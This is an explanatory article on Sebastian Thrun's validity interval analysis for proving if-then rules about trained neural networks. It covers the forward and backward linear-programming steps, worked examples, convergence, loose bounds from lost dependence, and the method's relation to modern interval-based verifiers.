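# Validity interval analysis and its relation to interval bound propagation in neural network verification

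## What problem was validity interval analysis meant to solve?

Validity interval analysis (VIA) is a method for proving if-then statements about a trained neural network, such as "whenever the inputs lie in these ranges, the network outputs yes". It tries to show that no input in those ranges is an exception by attaching an interval to each unit of the network and shrinking the intervals until they contradict one another or cannot shrink further. Sebastian Thrun developed VIA at the University of Bonn in the early 1990s, and the best-known account is Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994).

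Thrun's aim was rule extraction, which means finding rules that describe what a trained network does. But the method's central step is what researchers now call verification, which means proving or disproving that a network satisfies a given property for every input in a given set.

### Networks, boxes and proofs

The networks in question consist of simple units arranged in layers. The input units hold the numbers that describe a case, for instance the joint angles of a robot arm. Every later unit does two small calculations. It multiplies the output of each unit that feeds it by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The total is the unit's net input:

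$$net_i = \sum_k w_{ik} x_k + \theta_i$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight on the link from unit $k$ to unit $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the bias. The unit passes its net input through a transfer function, usually the sigmoid $\sigma(net) = 1/(1+e^{-net})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, $x_i$, is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit has incoming weights 4 and −2 and a bias of −1, and the two units that feed it have activations 1 and 0.5, its net input is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and its activation is about 0.88.

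Units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units. Training sets the weights and biases from examples, but ordinary training does not ensure that a hidden unit has any particular meaning. To get a yes-or-no answer from a network with one output unit, the user picks a threshold, say 0.5, and assigns the input to class C when the output activation exceeds it.

A rule states that every input satisfying some condition gets a certain answer. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives an example in which five true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0, feed a single output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The unit outputs yes when its net input is above zero. The rule "if inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false, then yes" holds because its conditions give a net input of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and inputs 3 and 4 cannot lower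 it. Without the condition on input 5, the rule is false, because the net input can fall to −3 when input 5 is true.

When the inputs are real numbers, each condition is an interval with a lower and an upper bound. One interval per variable defines a box, which is a rectangle in two dimensions and what Thrun calls a hypercube in higher dimensions. The rules in Thrun's paper have the form "if the input lies in this box, then the class is C".

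Craven's network has only 32 possible inputs, so a rule can be tested on all of them. This procedure is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement, and complete, meaning that it settles every statement given enough time. A box of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so they can't all be tested. Accepting a rule because a large sample contains no exceptions is not sound, since an exception may lie between the sampled points.

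Linear programming offers a way around this problem. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1 and $x_1 + 2x_2$ is at most 2, the largest possible value of $x_1 + x_2$ is 1.5, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. This bound is useful in a proof because it holds for all of the infinitely many points that satisfy the constraints. Thrun built VIA on bounds of this kind.

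### What people wanted rules for

Rule extraction was a young field when Thrun took it up. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and place a large share of the literature in the following decade. Researchers' basic complaint was that a trained network is a black box. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, argued that it is hard to trust a network on real-world problems if its decisions can't be understood, and that what it has learned is nearly impossible to transfer to another kind of learning system.

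Towell and Shavlik also had a more specific use for rule extraction. They started from rules that experts had written, which could be incomplete or wrong, and built a network whose structure and initial weights encoded them. They then trained the network on examples to correct it, and extracted the corrected rules.

Safety was another motive. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, quotes the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle on networks in airlines and power stations, where the user should be able to validate the output "under all possible input conditions". This is a much stronger requirement than readability, because showing that a controller will never give a certain command takes rules without exceptions. Rules that agree with the network most of the time are enough for someone who wants insight into a set of data, and Craven's definition of the task requires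 only a comprehensible description that "closely approximates" the network's predictions. Thrun wanted exact rules, although comprehensibility remained the stated motive.

### Why most methods wrote a rule for each unit

The usual approach was to analyze the network one unit at a time. For each hidden or output unit, these methods find the combinations of incoming signals that switch it on and write them as rules. They then chain the rules together from inputs to outputs. Fu's KT algorithm, Towell and Shavlik's MofN, and Setiono and Liu's pruning method all work this way.

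Treating every unit as either fully on, with an activation near 1, or fully off, near 0, is attractive mostly because it simplifies computation. Each link then carries its whole weight or nothing, so finding when a unit is on becomes a search for sets of weights whose sum outweighs the bias. The signs of the weights narrow the search further. A positive link can only push the unit towards 1, so there is no need to consider that input's absence as a reason for the unit to be on. Craven calculates that $n$ true-or-false inputs give $3^n$ possible conjunctive rules, but only $2^n$ once the signs settle which form of each condition matters. For ten inputs, this reduces the candidates from 59,049 to 1,024. The search still grows exponentially, but only with the number of links into one unit, which may be small.

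Unit-by-unit rules are also easy to understand if the units have meanings. In Towell and Shavlik's networks, each unit initially had a meaning because it represented a named term in an expert's rule. The researchers assumed that training would not change those meanings much, and reported that it usually did not in the networks they examined. They also considered the on-or-off assumption mild, since a steeper sigmoid makes a unit behave more like a switch. Even so, they conceded that rules extracted from a reasonably complex network may leave out some cases and wrongly include others.

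### Thrun's objection

Thrun objects that most networks do not look like this. In an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce error, the internal representation tends to be distributed. Each concept corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, and each hidden unit takes part in many patterns. A single unit may therefore not represent any clear logical entity, so a rule for when it is on explains very little.

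Real-valued activations make the problem worse, because rounding them to 0 or 1 can change the result. Suppose an output unit has a bias of −6 and receives links of weight 5 from two hidden units, whose activations are 0.6 and 0.55. The net input is 3 + 2.75 − 6 = −0.25 and the output activation is about 0.44, so at a threshold of 0.5 the network's output is "no". If a method treats both hidden units as fully on, the net input becomes 4 and the activation about 0.98, so the extracted rule gives "yes". Craven observes that hidden units with activations in the middle of their range are common in practice, and that a network often spreads a small number of useful features over a larger number of hidden units.

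Several groups built networks suited to rule extraction, with sparse connections, on-or-off units or special training. Thrun objected to requiring such networks for two reasons. The requirement would exclude most networks already in use, because their builders had not considered rule extraction. It would also discourage distributed representations, which many researchers believed allowed networks to generalise to new cases. Craven later argued that a network with a special architecture or training procedure is in effect a different learner, so extracting readable rules from it leaves open how to explain the network that performs best.

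In the 1994 paper, Thrun argues against unit-by-unit rules but doesn't test the argument experimentally. His main experiment uses a network that models a robot arm. He says that translating this network node by node would obviously be difficult, but he doesn't report trying it. His objection is convincing for networks trained from random weights on continuous data, but much less so for Towell and Shavlik's networks, which began as rules and mostly kept their meaning.

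Thrun's alternative was to analyse the network as a whole. The extracted rule involves only the inputs and the output class. Hidden units enter the proof as variables with bounds and need no interpretation. The method therefore needs no special training or on-or-off units, and it requires little of the architecture beyond a transfer function that always rises or always falls with its net input.

### Publication record

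Thrun first described the method in a University of Bonn technical report, *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* (IAI-TR-93-5, May 1993). The shorter, eight-page paper followed at the 1994 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). It appears in volume 7 of the proceedings, which is dated 1995, so later authors cite it under either year.

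The conference paper refers readers to the report for the full algorithm, networks with several output units, rules whose conditions are arbitrary linear constraints instead of boxes, and results on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial benchmark tasks.

### A method that surveys misfile

Later surveys classify VIA differently, and the label most of them use contradicts how it works. The labels come from the taxonomy that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle introduced in their 1995 survey, which sorts methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual units, pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs to its outputs, and eclectic methods mix the two.

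VIA is usually classified as pedagogical. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, writes that pedagogical methods do not analyse the network's internal weights, and immediately afterwards names VIA as one of them. Under Zilke's stricter definition, a pedagogical method may run the network and observe its outputs but has no access to any weight. VIA is then the first method in Zilke's pedagogical section. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) and *NN2Rules* (2022) also call VIA pedagogical.

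By these definitions the label is wrong. The linear programs in VIA contain constraints of the form

$$a'_i \le \sum_k w_{ik} x_k + \theta_i \le b'_i$$

where $a'_i$ and $b'_i$ are bounds on the net input of unit $i$. The weights and biases are the coefficients. Someone who could only submit inputs to the network and read off its answers could not write down a single one of these constraints. Craven's own method, Trepan, shows what a real black-box method looks like: it puts queries to the network, collects the answers and grows a decision tree from them, and it would work equally well on a classifier that was not a neural network at all. A reader who knows VIA only as "pedagogical" would expect something similar, with sampled inputs and approximate rules, and would be wrong on both counts.

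The confusion probably comes from conflating what a rule describes with what information is needed to extract it. Craven's thesis avoids this by classifying methods only by their rules. Methods are "global" if their rules describe the output classes directly in terms of the inputs, and "local" if they describe individual units. A global method can therefore still use the network's weights. VIA is global in this sense, and Craven discusses it under that heading as a more powerful version of an earlier interval test by Gallant.

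El Mekkaoui and colleagues illustrate how easily the two questions are confused. Their overview of earlier surveys treats Craven's "global" as equivalent to "pedagogical", which would make VIA pedagogical, but their own table of methods lists it as eclectic. Eclectic is the better label for VIA, because they define eclectic methods as those that examine the network's units but produce rules linking inputs directly to outputs.

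In the Oxford thesis *Explanation from Neural Networks*, Corbett-Clark (1998) had already proposed a separate class of "functional" methods, alongside decompositional and pedagogical ones. Functional methods map whole sets of values through the network, whereas pedagogical methods observe its output for individual inputs. Corbett-Clark puts only two methods in this class, Thrun's and a later one by Filer and Austin that uses interval analysis to carry boxes from the input space to the output space.

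## How does the method push intervals forward and backward?

VIA starts with a validity interval for each unit, a lower bound $a_i$ and an upper bound $b_i$ on the unit's activation $x_i$. To test a rule, the user gives the input units the intervals in the rule's condition and the output unit the interval that would make the rule false. The hidden units usually start at [0, 1], the full range of the sigmoid, because nothing is known about them yet.

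Thrun calls a set of activations admissible if some input makes the network produce it and every activation lies inside its interval. He calls the intervals consistent if at least one admissible set exists. VIA repeatedly removes the parts of the intervals that no admissible activations can reach. If nothing remains, the rule has no exceptions.

### One layer of weights

Thrun explains the procedure for two neighbouring layers, an earlier layer $P$ and a later layer $S$, with every unit in $P$ linked to every unit in $S$. He uses this layout only to simplify the description, and the method also works on networks with missing links or without layers. In principle it also works on recurrent networks, whose links form loops, but he did not examine them.

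The first obstacle is that a linear program accepts only linear constraints, and the sigmoid is not linear. Thrun gets around this by converting the intervals of the later layer. Because the sigmoid always rises, a unit's activation lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$ exactly when its net input lies between $a'_i = \sigma^{-1}(a_i)$ and $b'_i = \sigma^{-1}(b_i)$, where

$$\sigma^{-1}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

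For example, the activation interval [0.2, 0.9] becomes the net-input interval [−1.39, 2.20]. The activations 0 and 1 become minus and plus infinity, so a unit whose interval is still [0, 1] does not restrict its net input. The conversion loses no information.

The net input is a weighted sum of the earlier layer's activations, so everything known about the two layers now takes the form of linear constraints on those activations:

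$$a_k \le x_k \le b_k \quad \text{for every unit } k \text{ in } P$$

$$a'_i \le \sum_{k \in P} w_{ik} x_k + \theta_i \le b'_i \quad \text{for every unit } i \text{ in } S$$

VIA uses this system in two phases. The forward phase tightens the bounds on the later units. For each unit $i$ in $S$, one linear program finds the smallest net input that the constraints permit, and another finds the largest. The sigmoid turns these back into activations:

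$$\hat a_i = \sigma(\min net_i), \qquad \hat b_i = \sigma(\max net_i)$$

$\hat a_i$ replaces the old lower bound if it is higher, and $\hat b_i$ replaces the old upper bound if it is lower.

The backward phase tightens the bounds on the earlier units. For each unit $k$ in $P$, VIA minimises and then maximises $x_k$ under the same constraints. This step does not need the sigmoid, because the variables of the linear program are the activations of the earlier layer.

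"Forward" and "backward" refer only to which layer's bounds change. Both phases use the constraints from both layers, so even in the forward phase, a bound on one unit in the later layer can tighten the bound on another unit in that layer.

Suppose a later unit has net input $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations of earlier units and both lie in [0, 1], and its activation is assumed to be at least 0.7. In the forward phase, the largest possible net input is 2, so the upper bound on the unit's activation falls from 1 to 0.88. In the backward phase, an activation of at least 0.7 requires a net input of at least 0.847, so $2x_1 + x_2$ must be at least 1.847. This raises the lower bound on $x_1$ from 0 to 0.42, the value needed when $x_2 = 1$. The lower bound on $x_2$ stays at 0 because $x_1 = 1$ is enough by itself.

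Craven credits linear programming with making this backward step possible. Gallant's earlier test carries intervals only from the inputs towards the output, so an assumption about the output can't narrow any earlier interval. But simple interval arithmetic can also go backward without a linear program. In the last example, $x_1$ must be at least (1.847 − 1)/2 because $x_2$ is at most 1. Linear programming adds the ability to use all the constraints on a layer simultaneously.

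It also lets the user state conditions that are not intervals. Craven gives the case of a network with several output units, where the question is when one output has a greater activation than all the others. If the outputs share the same rising transfer function, the unit with the larger net input also has the larger activation. The condition that output 1 beats output 2 is therefore

$$\sum_k (w_{1k} - w_{2k})\, x_k + \theta_1 - \theta_2 > 0$$

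which is linear in the activations of the layer before. Conditions on the inputs can take the same form. For three true-or-false inputs coded as 1 and 0, "at least two of these are true" becomes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 2$.

### From one layer to the whole network

A network with hidden units has at least two layers of weights, and VIA treats them one at a time. A hidden layer is the later layer $S$ in one set of linear programs and the earlier layer $P$ in the next, so its validity intervals carry information between the two sets. When the output's interval tightens a hidden unit's interval, the tighter interval then constrains the inputs.

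Thrun says that VIA applies the process to all weight layers in turn and repeats it, but does not specify an order. The version below propagates the intervals forward through the network once, then sweeps repeatedly from the output back to the inputs.

```
VIA(network, intervals):
    for each weight layer, from first to last:
        FORWARD(layer)
    repeat:                                  # one pass = one sweep
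        for each weight layer, from last to first:
            FORWARD(layer)
            BACKWARD(layer)
    until no bound moves by more than a small tolerance
    return "converged" and the final intervals

CONSTRAINTS(layer):           # P = earlier units, S = later units
    for each k in P:   a[k] <= x[k] <= b[k]
    for each i in S:   inverse_sigmoid(a[i]) <= net[i]
                       net[i] <= inverse_sigmoid(b[i])
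    where net[i] = sum over k in P of w[i,k] * x[k], plus theta[i]

FORWARD(layer):
    for each unit i in S:
        low  = minimum of net[i] under CONSTRAINTS(layer)
        high = maximum of net[i] under CONSTRAINTS(layer)
        if no x satisfies the constraints: stop, "contradiction"
        a[i] = larger of a[i] and sigmoid(low)
        b[i] = smaller of b[i] and sigmoid(high)

BACKWARD(layer):
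    for each unit k in P:
        low  = minimum of x[k] under CONSTRAINTS(layer)
        high = maximum of x[k] under CONSTRAINTS(layer)
        if no x satisfies the constraints: stop, "contradiction"
        a[k] = larger of a[k] and low
        b[k] = smaller of b[k] and high
```

According to Thrun's 1993 report, in a passage that Zilke quotes, a run can end only when the intervals converge or produce a contradiction.

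Each visit to a weight layer requires solving two linear programs for each unit in $P$ and each unit in $S$. Thrun reports that his robot-arm network has four input, five hidden and four output units, so a full sweep takes 36 linear programs. He solved them with the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow until no neighbouring corner is better. Each program is small, but testing one rule may take several sweeps, and extracting a set of rules means testing many candidates. Thrun lists speed as the method's first limitation, but reports that it converged reasonably fast in all his experiments.

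### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show why the backward direction matters. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in [0, 1], and the units compute

$$h_1 = \sigma(4x_1 - 4x_2), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(4x_2 - 4x_1)$$

$$net_{out} = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$$

The two hidden units have opposite net inputs. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$ for every $z$, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ is always 1 and the output's net input is always 0.5, so the output activation is always $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62. If an output activation above 0.5 means "yes", the rule "for all inputs in the unit square, yes" is true.

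Taking the intervals forward does not prove it. The expression $4x_1 - 4x_2$ ranges from −4 to 4, so $h_1$ lies between $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$ and $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. The same holds for $h_2$. Adding the lower bounds and then the upper bounds gives

$$0.018 + 0.018 - 0.5 = -0.464, \qquad 0.982 + 0.982 - 0.5 = 1.464$$

so the forward pass places the output's net input in [−0.464, 1.464]. This interval is true but useless, because it includes both answers. Its lower end would require $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be at their minimum together. But $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ is lowest when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The calculation has lost the fact that both hidden units depend on the same inputs.

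VIA now assumes the opposite of the rule, namely that the output activation is at most 0.5. The inverse sigmoid of 0.5 is 0, so the output's net input must be at most 0. The first sweep starts at the output layer, where the constraints are

$$0.018 \le h_1 \le 0.982, \qquad 0.018 \le h_2 \le 0.982, \qquad h_1 + h_2 - 0.5 \le 0$$

The forward phase leaves the output's net input between −0.464 and 0. The backward phase then computes an upper bound on $h_1$. The two hidden activations can add up to at most 0.5, and $h_2$ is at least 0.018, so $h_1$ is at most 0.482. By symmetry, $h_2$ is also at most 0.482.

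The sweep continues to the input layer. An activation of at most 0.482 means a net input of at most $\ln(0.482/0.518) = -0.072$. The linear program for this layer therefore has to satisfy

$$4x_1 - 4x_2 \le -0.072$$

$$4x_2 - 4x_1 \le -0.072$$

The first inequality requires $x_2$ to exceed $x_1$ by at least 0.018, and the second requires $x_1$ to exceed $x_2$ by at least the same amount, so no $x_1$ and $x_2$ can satisfy both. VIA has found a contradiction in its first sweep, which proves the rule.

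Craven describes VIA as assuming that the hidden units in a layer act independently. This is true of the output layer's linear program, which allows both hidden activations to be 0.018 even though no input produces that pair. But the input layer's linear program constrains both hidden units in terms of the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. In this example, that restores enough of the dependence between the hidden units to complete the proof.

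Using both inequalities at once also saves a lot of work, because the linear program finds the conflict immediately. A program could instead apply interval arithmetic to one inequality at a time. The first inequality lowers the upper bound on $x_1$ from 1 to 0.982 and raises the lower bound on $x_2$ from 0 to 0.018. The second then lowers the upper bound on $x_2$ to 0.964 and raises the lower bound on $x_1$ to 0.036. Each round narrows the intervals only slightly, so if the program works only on these two inequalities, no interval becomes empty until the fifteenth round.

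### When one sweep is not enough

The proof was quick because the true net input, 0.5, is well above the 0 that VIA assumed as a maximum. Replacing the constant 0.5 by 0.9 makes the margin smaller:

$$net_{out} = h_1 + h_2 - 0.9$$

The true net input is now always 0.1. The rule still holds, and forward intervals still can't prove it, since they give [−0.864, 1.064].

Assuming again that the output's net input is at most 0, VIA obtains $h_1 + h_2 \le 0.9$. Each hidden unit is at least 0.018, so neither can exceed 0.882. At the input layer, $4x_1 - 4x_2$ and $4x_2 - 4x_1$ must therefore each be at most 2.012. Any inputs with $x_1 = x_2$ satisfy both constraints, so VIA has not yet found a contradiction.

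However, the forward phase at the input layer can use them to raise the lower bounds on the hidden units. The smallest net input for $h_1$ was −4. But if $4x_2 - 4x_1$ is at most 2.012, then $4x_1 - 4x_2$ is at least −2.012, and $h_1$ is at least $\sigma(-2.012) = 0.118$. The upper bound on $h_2$ has therefore raised the lower bound on $h_1$, and the upper bound on $h_1$ raises the lower bound on $h_2$ in the same way.

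In the second sweep, each hidden unit therefore takes up at least 0.118 of the available 0.9, and the cap on the other one falls to 0.782. The process then repeats:

| Sweep | Upper bound on each hidden activation | Upper bound on each hidden net input | New lower bound on each hidden activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 2.012 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.782 | 1.277 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.763 | 0.318 |
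| 4 | 0.582 | 0.331 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 0.482 | −0.072 | contradiction |

The cap falls by 0.1 in each sweep because the true sum, 1, exceeds the assumed maximum of 0.9 by 0.1. Once the cap drops below 0.5, both hidden net inputs must be negative, which is impossible when they sum to zero. The fifth sweep ends in the same two inequalities as before.

The proof needs both phases. The backward phase at the output layer lowers the upper bounds on the hidden units, and the forward phase at the input layer raises their lower bounds. The cap would stay at 0.982 without the backward phase and stop at 0.882 without the forward phase. Until the contradiction appears, $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each still take any value from 0 to 1, and all the progress is in the hidden intervals.

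### Why no admissible activation disappears

VIA replaces a bound only if the new one is tighter, so an interval never widens. With exact arithmetic, the linear programs would guarantee this even without that check, because their constraints include the unit's old bounds. The minimum therefore can't be below the old lower bound, and the maximum can't be above the old upper bound.

More importantly, shrinking never removes an activation that belongs to an admissible set. Suppose some input makes the network produce activations that all lie inside the current intervals. The activations in the earlier layer then satisfy the first group of constraints. They also satisfy the second group, because they produce the net inputs of the later units, whose activations lie inside their intervals too. They are therefore a feasible point of the linear program. The minimum can't be higher than the value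 at that point and the maximum can't be lower, so the activation stays inside the new interval. The same reasoning applies at every later step, however many sweeps there are.

If a linear program has no solution, no admissible set of activations exists. Finding a solution does not guarantee that one exists, because the linear programs may allow combinations of activations that the network never produces.

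Researchers who solve constraints with intervals require the same properties of their methods. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot define a propagator as a function that never enlarges a box, never discards a solution of its constraint, and never gives a looser result from a tighter starting box. VIA's steps meet all three conditions in exact arithmetic. Because of the third condition, the order in which VIA processes the layers mostly affects efficiency. The number of sweeps may change, but the intervals approach the same limit as long as every layer continues to be processed.

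Computers do not use exact arithmetic, though, and a rounding error can push a bound slightly too far and exclude a real solution. Tsao and Talbot found such errors in current software. The graphics-processor version of the verifier PyRAT gave two wrong results on nine networks from a benchmark that tests whether verifiers give correct answers. In a separate test on a set of trigonometric equations, three of the six values returned by Gurobi, a widely used optimisation program, fell outside intervals guaranteed to contain the true solution. Those three values were off by amounts around the fourteenth decimal place. An error of that size could not affect the contradiction in the worked example, where the gap between the two inequalities is 0.144, but it could matter when the gap is close to zero. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Thrun's 1994 paper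 does not discuss rounding, so its guarantee covers the mathematical method but not necessarily a program that runs it.

### How many sweeps it takes

Thrun argued only that the bounds must eventually converge, because they can only tighten and can't pass each other without a contradiction. Maire (2000) studied the speed of convergence in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, because the computation each refinement takes matters when testing many rules. The paper proved that the method always converges in one run for a network with a single layer of weights, and at an exponential rate on average for networks with more layers.

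With a single layer of weights, a second run changes nothing because the new bounds are the smallest and largest values that the existing constraints already allow. Adding them as constraints excludes no further points. In the earlier example with net input $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the requirement that the unit's activation be at least 0.7 already implied the bound $x_1 \ge 0.42$. With two layers of weights, another run can help because the hidden intervals have changed, so the constraints on one side of the hidden layer now include bounds derived from the other side.

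An exponential rate means that the remaining distance to the final intervals shrinks by roughly a constant factor each time. A small change to the worked example shows this. Keep the same hidden units, but let the output's net input be

$$net_{out} = h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 0.7$$

and assume again that it is at most 0. Some inputs really do satisfy this assumption. Since $h_2 = 1 - h_1$, they are the ones for which $h_1$ is at most 0.4. VIA does not know this equation, but its sweeps lower the cap on $h_1$ from 0.982 to 0.691, 0.546, 0.473, 0.436 and 0.418. The distance from 0.4 halves with each sweep after the first. The cap gets as close to 0.4 as anyone could want but never reaches it, which is why the pseudocode stops at a small tolerance instead of waiting for the bounds to stop moving altogether.

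In this case the input intervals shrink too. For $h_1$ to be at most 0.4, $x_2$ must exceed $x_1$ by at least 0.101. In the limit, the backward phase therefore lowers the upper bound on $x_1$ to 0.899 and raises the lower bound on $x_2$ to 0.101. Any exceptions to the rule must lie inside this smaller box.

Runs that end in a contradiction can follow a different pattern. In the example with the constant 0.9, the cap fell in equal steps because there was no consistent set of intervals for it to approach. The steps are smaller when the rule holds more narrowly. With a constant of 0.99, the cap falls by only 0.01 per sweep, and the contradiction appears on the forty-ninth sweep. A program with a tolerance of 0.02 would stop long before then and report convergence. Stopping early is safe, since the intervals still contain every admissible activation, but it can leave a true rule unproved.

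## What does a successful proof establish, and what does a failed one mean?

VIA proves a rule by contradiction. Suppose a network assigns class C whenever its output activation exceeds a threshold Θ. To prove the rule "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", the user assumes that the output activation lies in [0, Θ]. If VIA reaches a contradiction, the rule holds at every point in the box.

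The contradiction shows that no point in the box has the class "not C", so the original rule holds. Thrun slightly understates this when he writes that the contradiction proves the opposite rule, "if the input lies in this box, the class is not C", to be incorrect, and that the original rule therefore holds. Proving the opposite rule incorrect would not be enough, because a network that answers C on half of the box and "not C" on the other half makes both rules incorrect.

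A successful proof applies to the network, not to the system it models. Thrun trained his robot-arm network to predict the position of the arm's tip, so that a user can tell whether the arm would hit the table. Proving a "safe" rule guarantees that the network predicts a safe position for every input in the box. If the network wrongly predicts a safe position for some input in the box, the rule is wrong for that input too.

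If a rule's condition is not a box, the user also needs to check that some input meets it. Suppose the condition is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3$ for two inputs that each can't exceed 1. No input meets it, so VIA finds a contradiction whatever the user assumes about the output, and the rule is true only because it applies to no input. A box doesn't need this check as long as none of its lower bounds exceeds the corresponding upper bound, because it then contains at least one input.

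### When VIA finds no contradiction

If the intervals converge without a contradiction, the user can't conclude that the rule is false. The rule may have an exception, or it may be true and VIA's bounds may be too loose to show it.

Refuting a rule takes separate evidence, most simply a counterexample, which is an input in the box that the network puts in the other class. In the earlier example with $net_{out} = h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 0.7$, VIA converged and narrowed the search to a smaller box in which any exceptions must lie. Running the network at one corner of that box, $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, gives a net input of −0.19, so the network classifies that input as "no" and the rule is false.

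VIA can also refute a rule by itself if the user reverses the assumption. The user picks a smaller box inside the original one and assumes that the output activation there is above Θ. A contradiction proves that the network never outputs C in the smaller box, which refutes the original rule and proves the opposite rule for the smaller box.

Running VIA on the same box once with each assumption can be inconclusive. If neither run produces a contradiction, the box may contain both classes, or it may contain only one and VIA has failed to prove it. Current verifiers can be inconclusive too. JET, Tsao and Talbot's verifier, returns "safe", "counterexample" or "unknown". It reports a counterexample only after running the network on the midpoint of a box and finding that this input violates the property.

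### A true rule that VIA can't prove

A network with three hidden units shows how a true rule can remain unproved. Its two inputs lie in [−1, 1], and its units compute

$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_3 = \sigma(x_1)$$

$$net_{out} = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 + 0.2$$

The network answers "yes" when the output's net input is above 0. It always is. The net input is smallest at $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 1$ or −1, where it equals

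$$0.881 + 0.5 - 2(0.731) + 0.2 = 0.119$$

The rule "for all inputs in this square, yes" is therefore true with some room to spare.

Going forward, VIA places $h_1$ and $h_2$ in [0.119, 0.881] and $h_3$ in [0.269, 0.731]. The lowest net input that these intervals permit is

$$0.119 + 0.119 - 2(0.731) + 0.2 = -1.024$$

so the forward pass does not prove the rule. VIA then assumes that the output's net input is at most 0 and tries to shrink the hidden intervals. This time, however, the linear program for the output layer can reach both ends of every hidden interval without breaking the assumption:

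| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output's net input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.731 | −1.024 |
| 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.731 | −0.262 |
| 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.731 | −0.262 |
| 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.269 | −0.099 |

No hidden interval shrinks, so no input interval shrinks either. VIA converges in the first sweep without proving the rule.

None of the four combinations can occur in the network. In the first, $h_3 = 0.731$ requires $x_1 = 1$, but $h_1 = 0.119$ requires $x_1 = -1$. VIA misses this conflict because it never includes all three hidden activations and the inputs in the same linear program. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the assumption about the output shortened the hidden intervals, so the input layer's linear program could detect the conflict. Here, that program receives only the intervals it originally produced.

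### Lost dependence

This looseness comes from lost dependence, which occurs when a method treats units computed from the same inputs as if they varied independently. Lost dependence also made the forward bounds too wide in the first worked example. Wang, Pei and colleagues call it the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*.

In the three-unit network, the hidden intervals form a three-dimensional box. Only two inputs determine the hidden activations, so the combinations that the network can produce form a curved surface inside the box, and almost all points in the box can never occur. VIA can shrink the box only by moving its faces inward. To prove the rule, it would have to remove a region around one corner without moving any face, and intervals cannot describe the remaining shape.

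Craven points out that, because of this weakness, both VIA and Gallant's forward-only test may miss the most general valid rules and confirm only narrower ones. Thrun similarly noted in his own paper that linear programming analyses the weight layers separately, so the intervals shrink less than they could and correct rules can go undetected.

No choice of network removes the problem for forward interval arithmetic. Mirman et al. (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove. Their theorem doesn't cover VIA, whose backward phase recovers some of the lost dependence.

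How much precision VIA recovers depends on the case. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an aircraft network has two inputs, $x$ in [4, 6] and $y$ in [1, 5], and two hidden units that compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$. The steering angle is the first unit minus the second, and the user wants to prove that it is at most 20. The angle equals $x + 2y$, so it lies between 6 and 16, but forward intervals give [0, 22]. VIA would prove the property in one sweep. An angle above 20 would require the first hidden activation to be above 25 and the second to be below 7. But when $x + y$ is at most 7, $2x + 3y$ is at most 17 for inputs in these ranges, so no input meets both conditions.

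Thrun suggested replacing linear programming with a non-linear method that considers several weight layers at once. Later verifiers do this with relaxations that span several layers. He also warned that an efficient non-linear method might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately, and the three-unit network shows why. If a program searches for the lowest net input by moving downhill from the centre of the square, it stops immediately because the slope there is zero in every direction. It reports a minimum of 0.2, but the true minimum is 0.119. If the constant in the network were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the program would report 0.05 and accept the rule, although the net input at two corners would be −0.031. A linear program has no such false minima, so its bounds can be used in a proof.

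VIA is both sound and complete for a network with a single layer of weights. The output's net input is a linear expression in the inputs, so one linear program represents the whole problem without losing any dependence between variables. The rule is true if this program has no solution, and any solution is a counterexample.

The convergence rate that Maire proved for networks with more layers describes how fast the intervals settle, not whether they prove anything. In the three-unit network, the intervals settle immediately without proving anything, whereas the earlier example with the constant 0.99 needed forty-nine sweeps but did prove its rule.

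### Cutting the box into pieces

A rule that VIA can't prove for a whole box may be provable piece by piece. If the pieces cover the box and VIA finds a contradiction on each of them, the rule holds for the whole box. One of Thrun's search procedures replaces an unproved rule with more specific ones for parts of its box.

Halving the square in the three-unit example along $x_2$ lets VIA show that any exception must have $x_1$ of at least −0.44, but it finds no contradiction on either half. With four equal slices, cut at $x_2 = -0.5$, 0 and 0.5, VIA proves the rule.

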